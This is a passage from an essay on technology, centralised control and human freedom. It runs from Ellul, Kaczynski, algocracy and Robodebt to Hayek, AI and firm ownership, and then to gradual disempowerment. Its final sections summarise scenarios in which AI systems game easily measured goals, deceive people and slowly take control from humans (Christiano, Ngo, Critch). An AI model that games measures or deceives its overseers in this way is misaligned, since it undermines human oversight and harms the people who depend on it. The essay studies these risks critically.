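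The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* reports other criticisms, including a sociologist's view that Ellul's thesis was largely true by definition, so no evidence could refute it. The philosopher Albert Borgmann said that Ellul used technology to explain everything but left technology itself unexplained. Ellul was less fatalistic than these criticisms suggest. He considered his forecast probable, but said it would come true only if people failed to assert themselves, and he campaigned to protect a stretch of coast from mass tourism.

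The critics are right that people shape technology, but most of their examples concern generals, officials and owners. The choice some people had about computers did little for those who later had none. If a few people made the important choices, though, then concentration of control caused the loss of freedom, not complexity.

### Whether the change is a loss

Even if all four premises were true, people might have gained more than they lost. Moen (2019) argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski avoids this possibility by judging harms by a double standard. Kaczynski admits that people without modern technology are powerless against disease, but says they can accept this risk stoically because it is nobody's fault. Moen asks why people in industrial societies couldn't be just as stoical about their own problems. He notes that Kaczynski worries about power stations failing but not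 about rain failing, and about oppression by bureaucracies but not by tribes. Kaczynski also ignores the benefits of modern technology, although average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century.

Kaczynski applies the same double standard to leaving society. He concedes that the law lets anyone go and live in the wild, as he did, but considers the opportunity worthless because society gave it. Moen observes that industrial society "simply cannot win" on those terms.

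A defender could save part of the distinction by appealing to Berlin, who didn't count mere incapacity as a lack of freedom, or to Pettit, who thinks only agents can dominate. On either view, a disease can ruin someone's life without making them less free in the relevant sense, whereas an official can do both. But this defence would show only that people had become less free in one respect, not that they were worse off overall. Kaczynski needs the stronger conclusion because he wants everyone to give up modern medicine.

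Moen does accept two of his worries. People can't control what they can't predict, and nobody predicted that the printing press would help set off the Reformation. Competition also pushes people to adopt technologies before anyone can regulate them properly.

### Decisions that people cannot understand

People can put up with a great many rules if they can find out how the rules apply to them and object to mistakes. The philosopher John Danaher thinks that automated decisions may take this ability away. His paper *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. An official may still sign every decision, so the term doesn't mean that machines seize power.

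He argues that a legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy even if the decisions are good. He separates this from the more familiar worry about privacy, since a system could collect everyone's data openly and still reach its decisions in ways nobody can follow. Understanding matters particularly for appeals, because a person who doesn't know which facts counted against her can't show that one of them is wrong.

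Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's "chaotic storage". Software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so very different products end up side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route the software plots. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but nobody could keep track of the locations unaided. The example is rather mild, because a worker has little reason to dispute where a book is. Danaher worries that governments could come to depend on similar systems to decide whom to audit or arrest.

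Danaher thinks that if the state can coerce citizens based on a system's result, they should be able to examine the factors behind that result. He doesn't think it is enough for them to know roughly what the system does, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders. He sees several obstacles. Companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets, and agencies hide theirs so that people can't game them. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and programmers often can't tell exactly why their system produced a particular result. New software also usually runs on top of older software written by other teams. Putting a human in charge of the final decision may not help, because an official who can't follow the system's reasoning has little basis for overruling it.

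Danaher is reluctant to recommend getting rid of these systems. They can help understaffed tax agencies find evasion that people would miss, and a carefully designed one might be less biased than the officials it replaces, though it might also copy their biases. Human experts are not always transparent either. Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable, who may be unable to explain their reasons to everyone else.

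Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense, so he concludes that critics of algocracy need a different basis for their case. One possible basis is the conduct of the people who choose and run the algorithms, since they clearly have obligations.

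### Robodebt

That conduct was central to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, up to a full year, so officials spread the total evenly over the fortnights. According to the official inquiry's description, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, they assumed an overpayment wherever this average exceeded what the person could earn without losing benefit. They then took the money from her current benefits, arranged repayments or sent debt collectors, and could seize her tax refund.

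Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then stops work and claims them for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The calculation therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight when she earned nothing, and she appears to owe money. An expert report for the inquiry, summarised on Austaxpolicy, found the method "completely flawed", especially for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reported that the scheme in effect made recipients prove they had no debt, when the welfare agency should have had to prove they did.

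The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,070 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's later statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. The New Daily (2026) reported that some people went without food or took their own lives as a result.

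Public criticism of the scheme was heavy by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$112 million and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero. The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and lawyers successfully appealed against the settlement. In June 2026 Judge Beach approved a new settlement of A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) assigned A$475 million of this to compensation. The New Daily put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

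Robodebt only partly fits Danaher's argument. The averaging was simple arithmetic that anyone who saw it could follow. Beach also refers to ministers' and officials' "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" the scheme's unlawfulness, so different people in office might have ended it much sooner. And contrary to premise 4, the government removed this one part without dismantling the benefits system.

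The Robodebt case is evidence that people can win their appeals without changing the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Those tribunals could at least identify the faulty step. If a machine-learning model that nobody could interpret had produced the debts, recipients would have found it much harder to show what was wrong.

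## Whether complexity centralises control or disperses it

Robodebt went wrong partly because a central agency worked from each recipient's total income for the year, while the recipients knew in which fortnights they had earned nothing. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought every central authority faces this problem, and that it gets worse as an economy grows more complex. If he was right, complexity protects freedom to some extent, because nobody can run a complex economy well from the centre. Some recent writers think AI may remove this protection.

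### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against economists who believed that a planning board could direct a whole economy. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as a shipper's knowledge of which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty. In steps, his argument is:

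1. The knowledge needed to run an economy well is scattered among the people in it.
2. Much of it can't enter statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details.
3. Circumstances change so often that the centre would be acting on old information.
4. Prices tell people what they need to know about the rest of the economy.
5. (Conclusion) The "man on the spot" should therefore make the decisions, guided by prices.

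If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them have heard of the mine. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a reconstruction of Hayek's argument, points out that this coordination depends on institutions such as competition and property rights.

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that complexity makes central planning unworkable, whereas many of his contemporaries thought it made planning necessary. A single board could plan a simple economy, but once the relevant facts become numerous, "no one center can keep track of them". Interdependent people therefore don't always need orders from above. They still have to respond to prices, however, and Marx, as Roberts describes him, would call that another form of domination.

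### Whether AI reverses the advantage

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, described democracy and dictatorship as different data-processing systems. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers both in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody could process that much information centrally and still decide well. Harari considers this one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. But AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better with more data. He concluded that centralisation, which had been the main handicap of dictatorships, might become their decisive advantage.

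His example is an authoritarian state that sequences everyone's DNA and collects all medical records in one place, whether or not people agree. He thinks its medical research would be far ahead of that in countries that keep such data private. But Hayek had already conceded that experts might command scientific knowledge best, and a genome is easy to record in a standard form, so the example doesn't show that a ministry could use the kind of local knowledge the shipper relies on.

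Central data processing also doesn't require a dictatorship, since a democracy can pool medical records under laws that voters can repeal. Nor does a dictatorship have to process everything centrally, because it can leave most of its economy to markets. Harari said only that AI "may swing the advantage", and he allowed that other new technologies might spread information and power instead.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, raised a different objection in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He read Hayek as concerned with how people create knowledge as well as how they use it. Someone who opens a shop finds out whether local people want one, and until then that knowledge doesn't exist for a central computer to collect.

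### When central ownership pays

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) made the dispute more precise in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* with a model of who should own a firm's assets. The simplest version has a headquarters, two local managers, and assets that might be two cafés.

First, the three parties agree on who will own the cafés. Then each decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance. Finally they divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on what it could have produced without the others. Ownership matters because people invest more when they expect to keep more of the proceeds.

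The comparison depends on two numbers. The first is the gain from coordination, λ (lambda), which is at least 1. A manager's effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters brings both cafés to their partnership as when the partnership has only hers. The second is local autonomy, α (alpha), which is the fraction of her effort's value, between 0 and 1, that she could still realise with her own café but no headquarters.

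Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory that gives each party the average of what it would add if the parties arrived in random order. In half of the possible orders, a given manager arrives before headquarters and can only work alone, because the managers can't work together without headquarters. In a sixth of them she finds headquarters but not the other manager, and in a third she finds both.

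Suppose some extra effort by one manager would add $60 a week in partnership with headquarters and her own café, and that α is 0.5, so it would add $30 if she worked alone. The cases in which all three are present contribute the same under either kind of ownership, so they drop out of the comparison. The rest of her reward is:

- If she owns her café: 60/6 + 30/2 = $25.
- If headquarters owns both cafés: 60λ/6 = $10λ, because without headquarters she has no café to work in.

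Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if 10λ is greater than 25, which means that λ must exceed 2.5. In general, λ/6 must exceed 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives the condition:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has stronger incentives when it owns the cafés. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to produce more in total. If a manager could achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination would be enough. If she could do just as well alone (α = 1), λ would have to exceed 4.

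### Knowledge that managers cannot hand over

Hayek would have objected that the managers' knowledge is also an asset. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of local tastes and suppliers, and that she can't pass this knowledge on. Owning the second café then no longer helps headquarters when it works with the first manager, because only the second manager knows how to run it. The gain λ disappears from the manager's reward. In the example, she would get $10 under central ownership and $25 if she owned the café, however large λ had been. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership always produces more.

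AI can bring λ back by turning the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an example like Hayek's, in which a shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which lorries were running half empty or which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. They think machine-learning systems using Walmart's sales data can reverse that advantage. AI can also study transcripts and recordings of people at work to learn skills they struggle to put into words.

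Once the knowledge can move with the café, the condition for central ownership is again λ > 1 + 3α. Transferable knowledge therefore makes central ownership possible, but managers should still own their cafés where coordination adds little.

It is also uncertain how much knowledge will move. *Hivemind* (2026) reviews research on why so much know-how stays with the people who have it. Many are too busy to explain what they know or rarely talk informally with those who need it, and some deliberately hide it from colleagues. An employer could get around some of these obstacles by recording people as they work, using surveillance to overcome complexity.

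### Limited capacity

A headquarters that could obtain all this knowledge might still be unable to process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The factor N/K appears because only K of the N managers benefit from coordination, and their gain must outweigh what all N lose by giving up their cafés. With two cafés and the capacity to process both, the formula reduces to 1 + 3α. The table gives the threshold for ten cafés when α is 0.5.

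| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ | Threshold if other cafés keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.06 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The last column changes one harsh assumption. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig state that a café that headquarters can't process misses out on the gain from coordination, but their equation for central ownership also gives the café no value in a partnership between its manager and headquarters. If the café kept its ordinary value there, the condition would be λ > 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1). More capacity would still favour the centre, but the threshold at K = 2 would be about half as high.

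In the part of the model closest to Harari's claim, an increase in processing capacity can make central ownership worthwhile even if coordination is no more valuable than before. The model assumes that λ is the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates. In practice, a tenth café might add much less than the second did.

### Forces in the other direction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves give several reasons why some decisions would stay local. AI may do badly in rare cases with little data, such as unusual diseases on medical scans. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. AI agents, like people, can't write contracts that cover everything that might happen, so some may need authority to act when the unexpected happens. Laws may also limit centralisation, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect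 the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though not necessarily at a steady rate. Quick reactions to local events could be especially valuable in turbulent periods.

Delay remains a problem even with unlimited capacity. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes how a centre that waits for a synchronised picture of more places can coordinate them better, but has to act on older information. This is a modern version of Hayek's point about change, and faster computers only partly answer it.

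In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI might centralise power within organisations but thinks it could equally disperse it. He points out that headquarters has unspoken knowledge too. A café chain's central office knows about marketing and supply chains, while many of the local manager's decisions are already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes the central office's knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outward, but maintain that central ownership is more attractive where λ is high and α is low.

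Goldfarb next argues that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. In the model, this would raise α, and an increase from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the threshold with two managers from 2.5 to 3.7. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will increase λ and K by more than it increases α. Neither paper measures any of the three.

Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. He says wide adoption depends on competition among AI developers and on regulation, and thinks freely available models would help.

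He offers online platforms as a way to coordinate without central decisions. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace provide payments and logistics, while thousands of independent sellers choose what to sell. But the sellers may still depend on the platform. Lazar pointed out that the owners of such intermediaries can change the algorithm at will, and a seller who gets all her customers through one marketplace would find it very hard to leave. So a platform can spread decisions among many people while its owner keeps control of the terms.

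Both papers cite the forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present it as a sign of centralisation, and Goldfarb says it could equally mean radical decentralisation. Both readings can be true, because a founder would not need any employee's cooperation to run the company, but if a thousand such companies competed, no founder would control the market.

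### What has happened to firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest evidence comes from two American retailers. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies began using a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central managers decided which items each store would stock and how many.

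They also report that American retailing has become more concentrated. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of sales and employment in firms with a single establishment fell from about half to about a third. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today.

These figures don't isolate the effect of technology. Suburban growth, cheap imports and merger policy may also have helped the big chains, and most of the change came before modern AI. Concentration is also different from centralisation, because a chain of a thousand shops can let every manager choose the stock, while an independent shopkeeper can leave everything to software. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, so some towns may have ended up with more shops to choose from.

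The two company histories are better evidence, because managers in them lost discretion to a computer system. But they are only two cases, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig picked them as striking demonstrations. Research on other industries has found that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff. One study found that large investments in software predicted later gains in market share. This makes it more plausible that technology caused the growth, though ambitious firms might have bought more software and also grown for other reasons.

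Surveys from 2026 leave little doubt that large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. This counts against Goldfarb's expectation of wide diffusion, though surveys of firms can miss some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it.

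Large companies don't always use AI intensively. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the top 5% of American public companies by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organisations, but that larger adopters used it less per employee. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that 11% of these very large companies had AI deeply integrated into their business in 2025, and that adoption increased with the number of employees only among technology firms.

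The most direct evidence on concentration is in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), which uses the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills to estimate how much each industry was adopting AI. From 2010 to 2018, when one industry's share of these advertisements grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its top firm's share of sales also grew by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025 the difference was only 0.1 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although AI was spreading faster than before.

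To explain the change, Firooz and colleagues built a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms can afford it first, and as AI gets cheaper they use more of it and take customers from their rivals. Later, smaller firms adopt it too and win some of those customers back. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. About 18% of American firms already use it, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as AI spreads further.

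That forecast favours Goldfarb, but the study's evidence is a set of correlations among publicly listed companies. In both periods, industries that adopted more AI also had faster growth in markups, the gap between prices and costs, so large firms haven't obviously lost market power. The model also assumes that new AI suppliers can enter the market whenever it is profitable, but Acemoglu worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the technology and that much of humanity might get its information from one model. Thousands of small firms could compete with one another while depending on the same few AI suppliers.

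The evidence from new businesses is also mixed. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and other digital products. Launches rose by 40% between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. Yet much of the growth came from short-lived experiments, and teams took a larger share of the top rankings than before. AI seems to have helped individuals enter the market more than it helped them reach the top. However, a team could be just two people, so the result isn't evidence that large corporations are winning.

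None of these studies measured whether AI moves decisions from local managers to headquarters, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list that as a question for future research. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) describes earlier work that found firms closer to the technological frontier, and those in more varied environments, were more likely to decentralise. The opposite happened at Mrs. Fields, which suggests that the effect of a new technology on managers depends heavily on the kind of business.

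### From efficient firms to political freedom

Even if AI does favour headquarters, several steps separate an efficient firm from a population that has lost its freedom:

1. AI makes it efficient for headquarters to own more and to leave less to local managers.
2. Firms therefore grow and merge until a few of them own most of the economy.
3. The people who control those firms turn their economic power into political power.
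4. Everyone else loses self-government.

The model supports only the first step. Goldfarb says he has "quibbles with the leap" from it to sweeping conclusions about command economies and socialism. He remarks that, by the same logic, the possibility of decentralisation would mean that AI might bring a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's three parties choose their arrangement together, without coercion, and all of them end up cooperating whoever owns the cafés.

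One loss in the model matters for freedom. When headquarters owns the cafés, a manager who leaves has nothing to work with, so she loses more by leaving. She would be less dependent on headquarters if another chain would hire her, but the model has no other chains. The next section covers workers' loss of bargaining power.

Hayek would have considered the second step the most important. He believed that people can decide what to do with their lives only because many independent owners control the means of production. He thought a rich employer had much less power over him than a minor official who could decide how he was allowed to live and work. On this view, the manager of a Mrs. Fields shop could take orders from a computer all day and still be politically free, since she could resign, criticise the company and vote as she liked. Hayek also thought that monopolies came mainly from government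 policy, not from technology. He may be wrong about that if λ and K keep rising, but four retailers with 40% of the market are still far from a single owner.

For the third step, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that concentrated industries can lobby more effectively, and that companies whose AI systems select and summarise information become gatekeepers of public debate. They think the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account. Competition law and rules about data could therefore weaken the link.

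A government can also take away people's freedom without running the economy efficiently. Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. The Australian government likewise kept Robodebt going for years after its errors had become public. Hayek gave good reasons to expect central planners to plan badly, but that deters only rulers who care about the economic damage. Rulers have most reason to care when they need a productive economy to pay their soldiers or keep up with rival states, and if Harari is right, AI would reduce the damage that central control does to their economies.

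## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing power

Rulers who need a productive economy also need the people who work in it, which gives those people some influence even where they can't vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could take this influence away. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Firms and governments could bring it about just by adopting whatever works best for them, without any plot by rulers or rebellion by machines.

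### Being needed as a form of control

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken.
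4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so people who lose influence over one may lose it over the others.
6. (Conclusion) People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

A shopper who boycotts a company exercises explicit control. A nurse has implicit control over a hospital because it can't run without her, so it has to pay her and treat her tolerably. Soldiers have the same kind of control over a government because they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may matter more than explicit control, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

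For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The two figures are connected because most people depend on wages to buy things. If AI did the work, firms would have less reason to make what people want, unless someone redistributed the money.

History only partly supports this. American cotton planters needed their slaves' labour and treated them appallingly, so being needed doesn't guarantee much freedom. And Britain paid heavily to end the slave trade even though the slaves had very little bargaining power, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo has pointed out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour. But they think this reliance limited how far such abuses could go, because systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

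Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write and pass on ideas among themselves would remove that limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. People could then get another company's model to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. The researchers consider the actual harm small.

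### From automation to policy

Several feedback loops could connect these losses. One of them runs through taxes:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper.
2. Wages shrink, and the government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits.
3. The government depends less on its citizens' skills and cooperation, so it loses less by ignoring them or cutting back their rights.
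4. AI companies use their growing wealth to lobby for policies that favour more automation, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from workers. If strikes cut those workers' output by a quarter, the government loses about $20 billion, a fifth of its revenue. After automation, it collects $200 billion a year, only $10 billion of it from workers. The same strikes would now lose it $2.5 billion, just over 1% of its revenue, so it has much less reason to settle.

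Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would give the state economic leverage over people. They would depend on the government for their living just when it had stopped depending on them.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the loop. Elected politicians need votes no matter who pays the taxes. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they turn out to vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only while those in power honour them, and that governments have so far found it hard to rule without widespread voluntary compliance. If so, the loop explains why democracy might become easier to dismantle, but it doesn't show that a working democracy would start ignoring its voters.

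### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow much richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than ever, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

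A falling share of the economy can leave people with less of some goods, even if they have more to spend. If an economy grows tenfold while the share that people direct falls from all of it to a fifth, they have twice as much to spend as before. But the supply of land doesn't grow tenfold. If buyers divided it in proportion to their spending, people would go from having all the land to having a fifth of it. They could then have plenty of entertainment but too little food, because growing food takes land.

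Neither outcome has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and notes that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment.

### Steering by what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He assumed that researchers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people intend, and asked what would happen next.

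His answer starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps the campaigner more than Bob.

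People would use measures as stand-ins for what they care about, but the measures would reflect it less and less. A police force that has to reduce complaints might at first prevent more crime, but eventually it would hide its failures and suppress the complaints. For a while, people could notice such problems and improve the measures. As the system became more complex, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be any clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

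People also couldn't easily go back. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano said that almost all of the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world wouldn't want the changes reversed. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

### Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

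About two years after Christiano's essay, Ngo divided this argument into four premises and disputed each of them.

| Premise | Ngo's objection | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems pursuing measurable goals come to manipulate and deceive people | This takes general reasoning, and a system capable of that could also learn vaguer, better goals | A system may understand a better goal without being motivated to pursue it |
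| AI amplifies existing pressure towards measurable goals | Large companies have plenty of slack, governments can punish them, and most institutions barely respond to pressure | Competition need not get fiercer. Measurable goals become easier to achieve, so those who pursue them gain ground |
| Countries that slow down fall behind | Many may want to slow down, and military strength may depend on a few technologies | American defence officials already worry about falling behind China |
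| The system becomes too complex for people to correct | Automation also gives people better data, and millions of systems with simple goals would mostly cancel one another out | Those who succeed at measurable goals control a growing share of resources |

Ngo also thought Christiano had ignored two good reasons for optimism: new technologies usually do more good than harm, and people tend to stop uses that are clearly disastrous. Google's search engine, for example, has made people much better informed even though it optimises for easily measured quantities. Christiano agreed that people would benefit enormously, but he worried that their relative influence could still fall, because for the first time something other than human reasoning would be steering the future.

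Much of the dispute rested on a misreading. Ngo had taken Christiano to mean narrow AI systems, which don't act as agents and find solutions by blind trial and error. Christiano said he hadn't meant to limit his argument to such systems, and that he had in mind systems that understand the world in detail. In his argument, people use trial and error when they choose between systems they don't understand by looking at the results. Ngo then added a note to his critique saying that he had misinterpreted the argument and no longer fully endorsed what he had written about it. He became much more sympathetic to Christiano's view but didn't accept all of it.

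Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about what AI systems learn from training. A system that people reward for following instructions might learn to do what they want, or to do whatever they would rate highly. Ngo thought the first was more natural, since a system is bad at fooling people for most of its training. He also expected society to examine the most powerful systems far more thoroughly than any training process could, perhaps with whole academic disciplines. Christiano replied that such examination is still only a better measurement, and that a system can learn to satisfy measurements without pursuing what they are supposed to track. He had argued to pessimists that the chance of the good outcome, if people really try, is at least 25% or 50%, and was equally willing to tell optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%.

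The clarification makes the scenario more plausible, because capable systems could deceive people in ways simple ones couldn't. It also brings the scenario closer to agent takeover, and Christiano thought the slow decline might end abruptly.

### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) shifted attention from the goals of AI systems to competition between companies. In Critch's story, software firms develop an assistant that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, begin trading mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster than humans. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace their staff, who get very generous retirement packages,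 and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and lawyers can't show that low prices harm anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives aren't compatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

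Critch tells the story three times with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators adapt, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and other countries have to loosen theirs. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, no matter who is leading. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out the steps. Persuading one company to automate less would therefore achieve little, and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them might be easier.

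Competition alone can't explain the whole story. Shareholders also need drinking water, so if they still controlled their companies, they would have good reason to stop before the story reached its ending. Critch partly addresses this by supposing that the companies' real objectives are networks of parameters that even their boards can't interpret. But then the AI systems aren't doing what their owners want, and better alignment would help. The earlier part of the story, in which companies automate because their rivals do, is more plausible because it doesn't need this assumption.

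### The intelligence curse and states that live on oil

Kaczynski thought that rulers who no longer needed the masses' work could neglect them without consequence. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue something similar from economics, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work, will remove powerful people's incentive to invest in everyone else. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago compared AGI to coal or oil rather than to the steam engine, which made workers more productive. Oil takes great wealth to find and makes money for whoever controls it.

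Rentier states offer a comparison because they live on income from a resource and need little tax from their citizens. Many of them serve ordinary people less well than more diversified countries do, a pattern known as the resource curse. A related essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, raises concerns beyond inequality. A society whose wealth comes from data centres and factories would have less reason to care about people in general, and those already in power would be harder to displace.

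*Position* (2026), which recommends taxing AI use, takes the analogy with rentier states too far. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are far from poor but can't vote their rulers out. Those two countries are therefore better examples of relative disempowerment than of absolute disempowerment.

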